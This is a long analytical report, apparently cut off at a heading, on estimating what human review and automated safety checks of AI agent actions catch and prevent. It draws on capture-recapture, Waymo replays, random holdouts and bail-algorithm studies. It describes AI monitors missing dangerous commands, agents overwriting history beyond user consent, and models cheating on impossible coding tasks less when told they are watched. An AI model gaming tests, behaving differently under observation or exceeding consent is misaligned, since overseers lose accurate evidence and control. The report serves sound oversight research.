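The lab wants to know how many commands nobody caught, and the estimate misses more than two-thirds of them. The estimated total is still only 7% too low, because somebody caught nearly all of the commands in the total, and those don't need to be estimated.

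The estimate is so far off because the formula is very sensitive to how many catches people and software share. If they had made their catches independently, they would have shared about 127, and the formula would have been right. They shared 137, and those ten extra catches cut the estimate of commands that both missed from about 100 to 35. People caught only six commands that the software missed, so chance has some influence on the estimate, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

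People and software can share more catches than expected, even if neither influences the other, because some commands are easier for both to catch. Suppose there are 500 obvious dangers and 500 subtle ones, and each of two reviewers independently catches 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each catches 450, and 325 of those are caught by both. The formula gives an estimated total of 623 dangers, with 48 missed by both reviewers. The true total is 1,000, with 425 missed by both.

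If the lab applies the formula to the obvious and subtle dangers separately, it gets 500 for each, which is correct. Sorting catches by type, such as deletions and leaks, may therefore help, but only if the actions within each group are about equally hard to catch. Sorting also leaves less data in each group. Each reviewer caught only 50 of the subtle dangers, with 5 in common, so a small lab would have almost no data for the calculation.

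In Anthropic's study, testing people and the software on each other's catches gives a reasonable estimate of people's catch rate but a poor estimate of the software's. People caught 137 of the 937 commands that the software caught, or 14.6%, close to their true rate of 13.6%. The software blocked 137 of the 143 commands that people caught, or 96%, well above its true rate of 89%. The estimate for people is close because the software's catches include most of the dangerous commands. The estimate for the software is too high because people's catches leave out most of the commands that were hard to catch.

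This matters for OpenAI's claim, reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand, that its internal monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others besides. Because the monitor flagged all the employee-reported cases, the formula estimates that it missed nothing. But employees probably report the most conspicuous cases, which may have been easy for the monitor to catch.

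Estimates can also be too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that an estimate from two sources is too low if cases in one are more likely to appear in the other, and too high if they are less likely. Reviewers who specialise could therefore make the estimate too high. If one looks for deletions and the other for leaks, and each finds 50 dangerous actions with only one in common, the formula gives a total of 2,500. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs. Such low overlap could come from different interests, so it wouldn't show that the papers had many undiscovered errors. The French review recommends at least three sources, because with only two it is impossible to tell whether they depend on each other.

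A more reliable solution is to make one of the two catches a random sample. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does this for breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported some recurrences, and staff also examined the records of 200 patients chosen at random. Because the selection was random, an easily noticed case was no more likely to be in the sample than an obscure one. A random audit of approvals is independent of the first review for the same reason, so a lab that has the resources for one should prefer it to comparing two ordinary reviewers.

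Capture–recapture is still useful when two reviews already exist, as long as the lab treats the result as a probable minimum. If even 35 commands missed by both reviewers would be too many, the lab can act without a better estimate. The method also requires both reviewers to judge the same actions. In normal use, a command that the software blocks never reaches the human reviewer, so there is no overlap to count. The lab would have to let the software record its decisions for a while without enforcing them.

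### What each reviewer adds to the other

The same table shows how much each kind of review adds to the other. The software caught 800 of the 910 commands that people missed, or 88%, almost the same as its 89% on all commands. People caught 6 of the 116 that the software missed, or 5%, compared with 14% of all commands. Adding the software to human review would reduce the number of missed commands from 910 to 110, while adding human review to the software would reduce it from 116 to 110.

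A lab that knew only the two catch rates and assumed independence would greatly overstate what people add to the software. It would still predict the combined misses fairly well, at 100 instead of 110. The number of remaining misses and the value of an extra reviewer therefore need separate calculations.

The six catches might matter more than their number suggests, since the table doesn't show how much damage each command would have done. People may also do better on real requests that depend on what the user meant. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its software had allowed and found that in most cases the software had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, and could clarify this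 with one answer. Asking people only about such cases might make better use of their attention than asking them about everything, though the planted commands didn't test this.

### Test sets made of noticed failures

Labs often test a safeguard on dangerous actions from their own records. These are more realistic than invented ones, but they include only the actions that somebody noticed. This limitation applies to the 52 real actions used to test Anthropic's software, which missed 17% of them, or about nine. Anthropic says the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label the attempt.

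The later study gives some idea of how much this kind of selection can matter. The software missed 4% of the commands that people had caught and 12% of those they had approved, so a test set made only of people's catches would have put its miss rate at 4% when the true rate was 11%. If the 52 actions were biased to the same degree, a measured miss rate of 17% would correspond to a true one of about 45%. There is no good reason to expect exactly the same bias, especially as people found some of the 52 afterwards, with more time to look. But the true rate is more likely to be above 17% than below it.

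Invented test sets avoid this bias, but their results depend on what their designers chose to include. Anthropic's software missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same software on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and it missed about four in five dangerous actions, partly because agents could do damage through file edits that it doesn't check. Neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary work. OpenAI also relies on artificial cases to test its automated reviewer because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The reviewer caught 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

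Random audits can be used to build a test set that includes unnoticed failures. In the earlier example, the lab has 40 dangerous actions that reviewers caught and 6 that only the audit found, each of which represents 10. Suppose a new automated check misses 2 of the 40 and 3 of the 6. Counting all 46 equally gives a miss rate of 11%. Counting each audit finding as 10 gives (2 + 30)/100, or 32%. Six audit findings are too few to rely on, so the lab should keep adding new ones. It should also record how likely each action was to be audited, because it needs those probabilities to calculate the weights.

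## Can a stopped action be replayed to see what would have happened?

Even if a lab knows exactly how many dangerous actions its reviewers stop, it doesn't know how many would have done harm (the factor h in the formula for averted harm). The person who stepped in may not know either. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), which draws on interviews with Tesla owners who use the company's driving software, one driver said of a turn, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened."

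A replay is a simulation that starts from the moment of the intervention and continues as if nobody had intervened. The best-documented use of replays is in self-driving cars, where a safety driver who takes the wheel plays much the same role as a reviewer who denies a command.

### Waymo's safety drivers in 2019

In 2019, Waymo's self-driving cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained driver behind the wheel who could take over at any time. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) used replays to estimate what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*). The results describe Waymo's software and drivers in 2019, not its current cars, which carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel.

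A replay begins with the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with what its sensors recorded. Waymo fed these to the driving software and simulated where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. It used the software version that was running on the day of the takeover, because later versions had been improved using these same takeovers and would have made the 2019 cars look safer than they were.

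Waymo then checks whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as another road user, whose real movements the sensors recorded. An overlap doesn't always mean that a collision would have happened. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind seems to drive into it, but only because the real driver of that vehicle had no reason to brake.

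When the paths overlap, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded path with one from a model of how people brake and swerve. It fitted this model to data on real collisions and near-collisions. If the car and the other road user still collide, Waymo grades the severity by what the car hit and the speed and angle of impact.

Simulating only the takeovers is more credible than simulating whole journeys. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes both methods and notes that when only the takeovers are simulated, the software really was driving the car for the vast majority of the time.

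### What the drivers prevented

Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts with other road users, including one where a pedestrian walked into a stationary car. One of the 20 happened during 65,000 extra miles with nobody behind the wheel. In the replays, another 27 takeovers would have ended in contact if the driver had not intervened. In two of the real contacts, the driver had taken over beforehand and the replayed contact was worse than the real one, so Waymo counts those two as simulated. This gives the published totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

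By that count, the drivers prevented or softened 29 of 47 contacts, or 62%. If the two softened contacts don't count as prevented, and the one that happened with no driver in the car is excluded, the drivers prevented 27 of 46, or 59%. Sampling error alone gives that 59% a range of about 44% to 72%.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| At an angle, such as at a junction | 1 | 14 |
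| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The overall figure of 62% combines types of contact with very different results. In every actual rear-end contact, another vehicle hit the back of the Waymo car, usually while the Waymo was stopped or slowing, and a safety driver can do little about that. But the drivers prevented or softened 14 of the 15 contacts at an angle, most of which began when somebody else failed to give way. A lab deciding where to use its reviewers would learn more from a table like this one than from the overall figure.

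In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the replay ended without a contact. Counting every takeover as an averted collision would therefore have overstated the number of collisions the drivers prevented more than a thousandfold. Since the 29 contacts were less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. Waymo expected no injury in 16 of the 29 contacts. The other 13 each carried at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse, and five of those would probably have set off an airbag.

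A lab shouldn't assume, however, that only one denial in 1,000 averts harm. Waymo counted any switch out of automated driving as a takeover, and only a tiny fraction were for safety reasons. A narrower definition can give a very different ratio. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a study of events leading up to crashes, which found that 68% of takeovers happened when a collision was otherwise imminent. The two studies almost certainly counted different kinds of takeover. Before comparing such ratios, or similar ones for airline crews who deal with malfunctions, a lab has to check what counts as an intervention in each.

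### How far to trust the replays

Waymo's replays cover only a few seconds, and even that requires guesses about how other people would have acted. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) tries to generate the video a car's camera would have recorded had the car acted differently. It covers only about a second, in which other drivers can barely react, so their recorded movements remain valid.

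The results also depend on judgment. In one case, a vehicle was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. The simulated car braked to a stop, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. That is plausible, but if the driver had swerved, the number of simulated airbag-level collisions would fall from five to four.

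Each replay also has only one outcome, because Waymo's model always gives the same reaction to the same situation. If each of the roughly 29,000 takeovers with no simulated contact really had a one-in-1,000 chance of contact, because the other driver might have been looking at a phone, together they would produce about 29 contacts, as many as the replays found. A model of typical reactions would count none of them. The replays could also overcount, because some of the 29 simulated contacts might not have happened. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and suggest giving each outcome a probability instead.

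Waymo modelled other people's reactions only where paths overlapped, so that step could remove simulated contacts but not add any. The models are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the cases with different assumptions. Waymo also had an interest in finding few simulated contacts, because each one was a collision its software would have failed to avoid. A lab that wants to justify its review process would have an interest in finding many harms that would have happened without it.

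The study provides little evidence about serious harm. None of the 47 contacts was likely to cause a severe injury, but with no such events in 6.1 million miles, the true rate could still be as high as one every 2 million miles. The safety drivers were also unusual. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them, banned phones and monitored them for drowsiness, and their only job was to watch. An engineer who answers permission prompts while doing other work will probably do worse.

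Waymo's later record without safety drivers allows a rough check on the replays. The actual and simulated contacts together imply about 7.5 contacts per million miles if nobody had been behind the wheel. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) reports 20 contacts in the first million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a specialist on board. The gap is too large to be chance. The replays may have missed many contacts, but Waymo was also using newer software and had expanded into California, so different traffic may explain much of the gap.

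Favaro and colleagues explain that as a company drives more miles without a safety driver, it has less need to simulate such driving. Waymo announced in September 2026 that its cars had driven 270 million miles without a safety driver, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. That figure compares the software with ordinary drivers, so it doesn't show what a safety driver would add now.

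Critics have questioned that comparison too. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven trip. Waymo has since published results from many more miles, though it did the analysis itself. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that such comparisons are possible only for companies that publish their mileage. It also reports that over Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, the largest reduction compared with human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In 2019, safety drivers had helped most with roughly this kind of collision. The software seems to have become much better at avoiding such collisions, and a lab should likewise expect its replay results to go out of date when it changes its agents.

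### What robotaxi companies disclose

Repeating Waymo's study on other robotaxis requires knowing when people step in, and companies publish little about this. In March 2026, nine months after Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, the electric vehicle news site Electrek (2026) complained that Tesla had not disclosed how often its safety monitors intervened. Electrek estimated that the cars crashed once every 57,000 miles. Without the monitors, they would have crashed about every 28,500 miles if the monitors were preventing half of all crashes, or every 5,700 miles if they were preventing nine in ten.

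In May, Tesla made public its descriptions of 17 incidents, and Electrek found that a monitor had been present during all of them. Like any incident list, these descriptions leave out what the monitors prevented. In July, Tesla said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" covers every incident that matters, that record is compatible with an underlying rate of one such incident every 127,000 miles.

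Interventions can also cause harm. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, found five cases in Tesla's crash reports in which a remote operator had taken control, and all five ended in a collision. One operator drove up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and another touched a parked SUV at 0.4 mph. But crash reports cover only crashes, so the result would be five out of five even if operators had taken over another 50,000 times without crashing. Replaying the five cases could also show which cars would have stayed safely where they were if the operator had not taken over.

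Seven companies, including Tesla and Waymo, refused to tell US Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff help their cars, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Most of these staff advise the car instead of driving it, so their work differs from a safety driver's. Companies could publish such counts without technical difficulty. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) reports 183 takeovers in 14,292 km, or one every 78 km, by safety drivers sitting in cars that trainees were driving remotely. The count includes only takeovers in which the safety driver was right to correct the trainee.

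Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report when a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or other concern, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). California has published takeover counts for years, but the latest reports leave out services with a deployment permit, and the DMV warns that it didn't design them for comparing companies. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the reports to show that the company Nuro went from 2,044 miles per takeover in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The drop could mean that Nuro's software got worse, that its drivers became more cautious, or that they tested the cars on harder roads.

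The state is now dropping these counts. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026) says that the new rules focus on measures such as system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that takeover reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. That is a fair criticism of the raw counts, but replaying the takeovers could have turned the counts into an estimate of what safety drivers prevent. Companies must still report takeovers that follow a system failure, but not precautionary ones.

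### Replaying a denied agent action

A denied command is in some ways easier to replay than a takeover, because a lab can copy files exactly and run the same replay many times.

The lab first needs a snapshot from the moment of the request, including the files, databases and settings that the action could affect, the agent's whole conversation, and the exact version of the model. The lab has to take the snapshot before the agent moves on, so it will probably need to take one automatically for every request and discard most of them later. Storage systems that save only what has changed since the last snapshot greatly reduce the space needed. If the lab also keeps snapshots for a random sample of approved actions, its auditors will still have the files they need.

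Next, the lab restores the snapshot as an isolated copy, with dummy passwords and no connection to the internet or live systems. Otherwise the replay could do the harm that the reviewer prevented. The agent may still need to contact outside services, so the lab has to supply stand-ins, such as a fake mail server that accepts messages without delivering them.

The lab then tells the agent that its request was approved and lets it continue. Running only the denied command would be simpler, but it wouldn't show what the agent would have done next. The agent might have noticed its mistake and restored the files, or gone on to delete the backups. The lab has to judge how long to let the agent continue. An hour may be enough for a broken website, but a corrupted dataset could go unnoticed for weeks.

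Language models can respond differently to the same prompt, so the lab should replay each stopped action perhaps 20 times. Suppose reviewers stopped 40 dangerous actions. In the replays, 25 never cause harm, 10 cause harm in half the runs, and 5 cause harm every time. The expected number of harmful events is 10 × 0.5 + 5 = 10, so h is 10/40, or 25%. With a single run per action, the lab could have counted anywhere from 5 to 15.

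People can grade the harm by estimating how long it would take to repair. If the ten harmful events would take an average of six hours each, the reviewers averted about 60 hours of work. The lab can then repeat the replays with its automated check and backups switched on. If only four of the ten harmful events still occur, these other safeguards would have prevented 60% of them, and human review averted about 24 hours of repair work beyond what the safeguards would have averted alone.

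The lab should also compare the replay with what the agent did after the denial, and count nothing as averted if the agent soon did the same damage another way.

### Which actions replay well?

| Denied action | What a replay can measure | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files or database rows | What disappears and whether backups restore it | Whether anybody needed it |
| Changing a configuration | Whether the service fails under recorded traffic | Conditions missing from the recording |
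| Taking wider permissions | What the agent does with them in the next few hours | Misuse weeks later |
| Sending a message to a person | What the message contains and who would receive it | How they would react |
| Leaking data | Which records become public | Whether anybody finds and uses them |

Deletions and configuration changes replay best because most of their effects happen inside systems the lab can copy. After a denied deletion, the files still exist, so the lab can check access logs to see whether anyone opened them over the next month. If nobody did, deleting them would probably have done little harm, unless they were records that people need only in an emergency. After a denied configuration change, the lab can record the requests users send over the next hour and run them through a copy of the service with the change applied. Waymo used the recorded movements of other vehicles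 in much the same way.

Messages are harder to replay because somebody has to guess how people would have responded. In AISI's case, a replay could test whether the malicious code worked, but not whether a maintainer would have accepted it without a warning from Demir, or how many people would have installed it. A language model could play the maintainer, but the result would depend heavily on whether the lab told it to be trusting or suspicious. The lab could try both and report the range.

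Simulating a data leak takes seconds, but the harm depends on what strangers do with the data and may come years later. It is more honest to report what would have been exposed, such as 12,000 customer records on a public website, and give a range for the possible harm than to invent a value for h.

Replays can also go wrong because of the agent. It may act differently if it infers from an old clock date or a missing network connection that it is in a copy. The company that supplies the model may also have withdrawn the version that made the request. A newer version might never make the same request, so the lab could replay only the command.

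A lab can check its replays against approved actions, because it knows how those turned out. If 20 approved actions did harm and the replays reproduce the harm in only 12, the replays miss 40% of the harmful actions, and the lab's estimate of h is probably too low. The lab should also replay approved actions that turned out to be harmless, to see how often the replays predict harm that didn't occur. Denied actions may differ from approved ones, though, and the only direct way to test the replays on them is to let a random few denied actions go ahead, which is acceptable only where the possible harm is small.

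## What can be learned by withholding review at random?

Letting a random few denied actions go ahead is one form of holdout. In a holdout, a lab withholds or alters review for a randomly chosen share of cases and compares them with the rest. Because the cases are chosen at random, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

The lab can let a random sample of the actions that reviewers deny go ahead, to learn how much harm the denied actions would have done. Alternatively, it can run randomly chosen sessions without review from the start to learn how much harm review prevents in total.

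### The whole effect of review

Planted tests, audits and replays examine only actions that reached a reviewer, so they can't measure B, the harm that review prevents or causes by changing what people and agents do. Withholding review from whole sessions at random measures B together with review's other effects. The lab compares the total harm in sessions with and without review, and doesn't have to label any action as dangerous. The difference includes the harm that reviewers stopped, the harm that never arose because people expected review, and any harm that reviewers caused.

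The comparison includes B only if users and agents know whether to expect review. With three groups, a lab can separate the effect of expecting review from the effect of the review itself. Here are some invented results:

| What the lab tells users and agents | Does a person review the session? | Hours of repair work per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| A person may review this session | Yes | 20 |
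| A person may review this session | No | 50 |
| Nobody will review this session | No | 60 |

The reviewers' decisions saved 30 hours, and the expectation of review saved another 10. The notice is true for both groups that receive it, because a person reviews some of their sessions, chosen by lottery.

Reviewers will notice some harm that would go unseen in an unreviewed session, which makes review look less useful than it is. The lab should therefore have somebody inspect sessions from every group afterwards, without knowing which group each came from. People also carry habits from one session to the next. An engineer who had a reviewer on Monday may still write careful instructions on Tuesday without one, which hides part of review's effect. Assigning whole teams to review or no review for a month or more reduces this problem but leaves far fewer units to compare.

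### Do agents behave differently when they expect a check?

Some models cheat less when told that a person will review their work. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 model 60 programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, so every pass involved cheating. The model cheated on 22 of them. With one added sentence saying that a person would review the work, it cheated on 6. On solvable tasks, such notices made no measurable difference to its success rate.

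The notice may have reduced cheating partly by reminding the model what the user wanted, and not only through the prospect of a check, because a plain instruction not to use the shortcut cut cheating to 1 task in 60. But the sentence "This session is recorded.", which mentions no rule, also cut cheating to 6 in 60. If a reminder accounts for most of the drop, a lab can get most of the benefit without employing a reviewer, and B is small when measured against a well-instructed agent. The effect also depends on the model. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 cheated on fewer than 3% of such tasks, so there was little cheating to deter.

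Other studies measured what models write. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between copies of a model and found that its vocabulary broadened more during a debate when the instructions said that somebody was monitoring it. The increase was about 24% to 25% with human observers and 22% with an automated one. With only 20 debates in each group, the difference between human and automated observers could easily be chance, and a wider vocabulary is weak evidence about harmful actions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested a more relevant behaviour, whether models that had received a hint mentioned it in their reasoning, and found almost no effect. They did so 21.8% of the time when told that someone was observing them, and 20.7% otherwise.

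Agents may also react to the experiment itself. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. A holdout that uses ordinary work gives the agent less reason to suspect a test than an artificial task does.

People change their conduct under scrutiny too, though this doesn't always reduce harm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied American judges who receive an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. Shortly before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterward. Misconduct by defendants barely changed. So a lab that sees more cautious instructions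 under review should still check whether harm fell.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. The data are selectively labelled because the decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether software could replace its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there were no repayment records to check.

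Human review of AI agents' actions has the same blind spot. When a reviewer approves an action that an automated check would have blocked, the lab can see whether it did harm, but when the reviewer denies an action that the check would have allowed, the lab never finds out whether it would have. Its records therefore include harm that only the check would have prevented, but not harm that only the reviewer prevented. A lab that compares the two using only known harm will tend to favour the automated check.

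### Letting a few blocked payments through

Payment companies face this problem whenever they block a charge. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes how Stripe dealt with it. Stripe's software scored each card payment for its risk of fraud and blocked those above a threshold. To find out whether payments above the threshold were fraudulent, Stripe let a small random share of them through and waited to see whether the cardholders disputed the charges.

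In Manapat's example, with made-up numbers, the software marks 100,000 of a million payments for blocking but lets through 5% of those, or 5,000. Of these, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 marked ones, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored too low to be blocked. The software therefore identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments, or 89%.

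The same calculation works for denied agent actions. Suppose reviewers deny 2,000 actions, all of which the lab can safely run in a contained setting, such as a staging server with frequent backups. The lab releases a random 5% there, and 8 of the 100 released actions prove harmful. Dividing by the release probability gives 8/0.05 = 160, so the denials averted about 160 harmful events. With only eight events observed, the true number could plausibly be from about 80 to 300. If the released actions had run on live systems, 8 of the 160 harms would have happened, and the denials would have averted about 152.

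The estimate replaces N × q × c × h in the formula for averted harm, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which denials were justified. Unlike a replay in an isolated copy, it includes the reactions of real colleagues and services, as far as the contained setting allows them.

As with audits, the probability doesn't have to be the same for every action. Stripe releases fewer of the payments that look most likely to be fraudulent, because they cost more to let through and the software is already fairly sure about them. The general method, called inverse-probability weighting, is

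**estimated harm averted = sum of (harm done by each released action ÷ its probability of release)**

Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 denials are minor and 500 are more serious. The lab releases 10% of the minor ones, and 6 of those 150 do harm. It releases 2% of the serious ones, and 2 of those 10 do harm. The estimate is 6/0.1 + 2/0.02 = 160.

This reduces risk but makes the estimate less stable, since two events now account for 100 of the 160. Stripe had the same problem when it tracked results over a moving 90-day window. A payment released with a probability of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, so the estimates jumped whenever one entered or left the window. Manapat suggests treating released fraud as a fixed budget, such as $10,000 a month, and spending most of it on borderline cases. That makes sense for improving a threshold, but a lab that wants to know how much harm its reviewers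 prevent should allocate more of its budget to serious actions, if it can release them at all.

Counting repeated attempts separately causes another error. A fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times, and an agent may retry a denied deletion. Manapat recommends releasing or blocking the whole payment session, since the attempts aren't independent. A lab should likewise release or block all of an agent's attempts at the same deletion together, and count them as one.

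The lab can also use the outcomes to test other safeguards. If an automated check would have stopped 6 of the 8 harmful actions in the first example, reviewers prevented only about 2/0.05 = 40 harms that the check would have let through. This estimate of marginal value is very rough because it rests on two events.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The best-developed evidence on whether human discretion improves on software comes from bail decisions. A judge can follow or overrule an algorithm's advice, much as a reviewer might overrule an automated check.

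*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. The study defined misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

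The court assigned judges by shift, so which judge a defendant got was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The misconduct rate among those defendants is roughly what it would be if everyone below that score were released, including the people stricter judges detained. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated to a judge who releases all of them to estimate how the algorithm would have done on its own. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a strict judge would look skilful just for releasing fewer people.

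At the judges' own release rates, overruling the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen whom to overrule at random. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, none of which the algorithm used, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Human discretion can therefore improve decisions when a person has relevant information that the software lacks, but most of these judges used such information badly.

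Without random assignment, Angelova and colleagues could have said only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Their results still rely on extrapolation, although several ways of extrapolating gave similar answers. The estimates are also too imprecise to identify which individual judges are good. A lab can copy the design without withholding any review, by assigning requests to reviewers at random and using the more lenient reviewers' approvals to learn about actions that stricter ones would deny.

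*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from a randomised trial covering 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge made every decision but saw an algorithm's advice in only half of the cases. Seeing the advice made the judge agree with the algorithm about 6 percentage points more often, but the decisions didn't become measurably more accurate. Following either the algorithm or the language model Llama 3 alone would have led to more needless demands for cash bail.

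Randomisation allows a comparison between the two ways of deciding, even though nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released. A lab could use the same arithmetic to test a new approval screen by randomly sending 10,000 requests to the old screen and 10,000 to the new one.

| | Old screen | New screen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved actions that did harm | 15 | 9 | −6 |
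| Denials | 100 | 130 | +30 |

Both groups should contain about the same number of actions that would do harm if approved. If reviewers approved 6 fewer of these with the new screen, they must have denied 6 more. The other 24 extra denials were of harmless actions. The lab learns this without releasing any denied action, though it still doesn't know the total number of harmful actions that either screen stopped. The lab would need a much larger trial to get reliable results, because these counts are small.

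This calculation assumes that the screen affects harm only through the reviewer's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues could assume the same because defendants didn't know whether the judge had seen the advice. Their design therefore deliberately excludes deterrence. Researchers who want to measure deterrence with a holdout have to tell people which group they are in.

A second trial, in Utah, produced the opposite pattern. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases, in which the judges were harsher than the algorithm. Judges who hadn't seen its advice required cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% for those who had. The advice improved decisions if needless bail is given enough weight relative to new crimes. Under some other weightings, the data don't show whether it did.

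Imai and colleagues also group defendants by whether they would commit a crime under each decision. Some would commit one only if released without bail, some only if the judge required bail, some in both cases, and some in neither. Denied agent actions fall into similar groups, and a denial averts harm only when the action is harmful and the denial stops it. A reviewer can't tell which denials will help from a score that predicts only how dangerous an action is.

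The city and Dane County results seem to conflict on whether people do better than algorithms because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm as lenient as each judge and counted misconduct. Ben-Michael and colleagues left the algorithm at its own, stricter setting and also counted needless bail as an error. An algorithm could rank defendants well and still perform badly in the second comparison because its threshold is too low. A lab should therefore compare its reviewers and its automated check at the same denial rate before deciding which is better at spotting danger.

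### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged Claude Code sessions with manual approval to those in auto mode, but did not assign sessions to the two groups at random. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested. But the way sessions ended up in each group could have produced the gap or hidden part of it.

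| Source of selection | How it could produce the gap | How it could hide part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Users chose their mode | They may have kept manual approval for riskier work | They may have given auto mode longer tasks, with more chances to do harm |
| Only flagged sessions counted | The system may have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode | The system may have overlooked more harm in manual sessions |
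| Auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks | Anthropic may have counted some of these risky sessions as manual | Anthropic may have counted harm that people approved against auto mode |
| An AI model judged whether the user had asked for the harm | It may have overlooked consent that users gave by clicking "approve" | It may have treated a careless click as a request |
| Only accounts that share data with Anthropic counted | Careful reviewers may be less willing to share data | Careless reviewers may be less willing to share data |

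The whole difference could come from how many sessions the safety system flags in each mode. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 63 involve serious unrequested harm, and the system flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the harmful sessions make up 6.3% of those flagged in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, although the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode or how many there were overall.

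In manual mode, standing permissions can also let many commands run without review, while auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions. The comparison is therefore partly between automated review and no review.

Its result does point in the same direction as that of the planted test with 1,053 testers, which didn't assign modes at random because both modes were tested on the same commands. Together, the two results make it unlikely that ordinary manual approval is much safer than auto mode for routine work. But the flagged sessions are very weak evidence of the size of the difference. Anthropic could learn much more by randomly choosing which mode new users start in, then comparing all the sessions in each group, including those of users who later switch. This would measure the effect of the default setting, which the company has to choose.

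### Where a lab cannot withhold review

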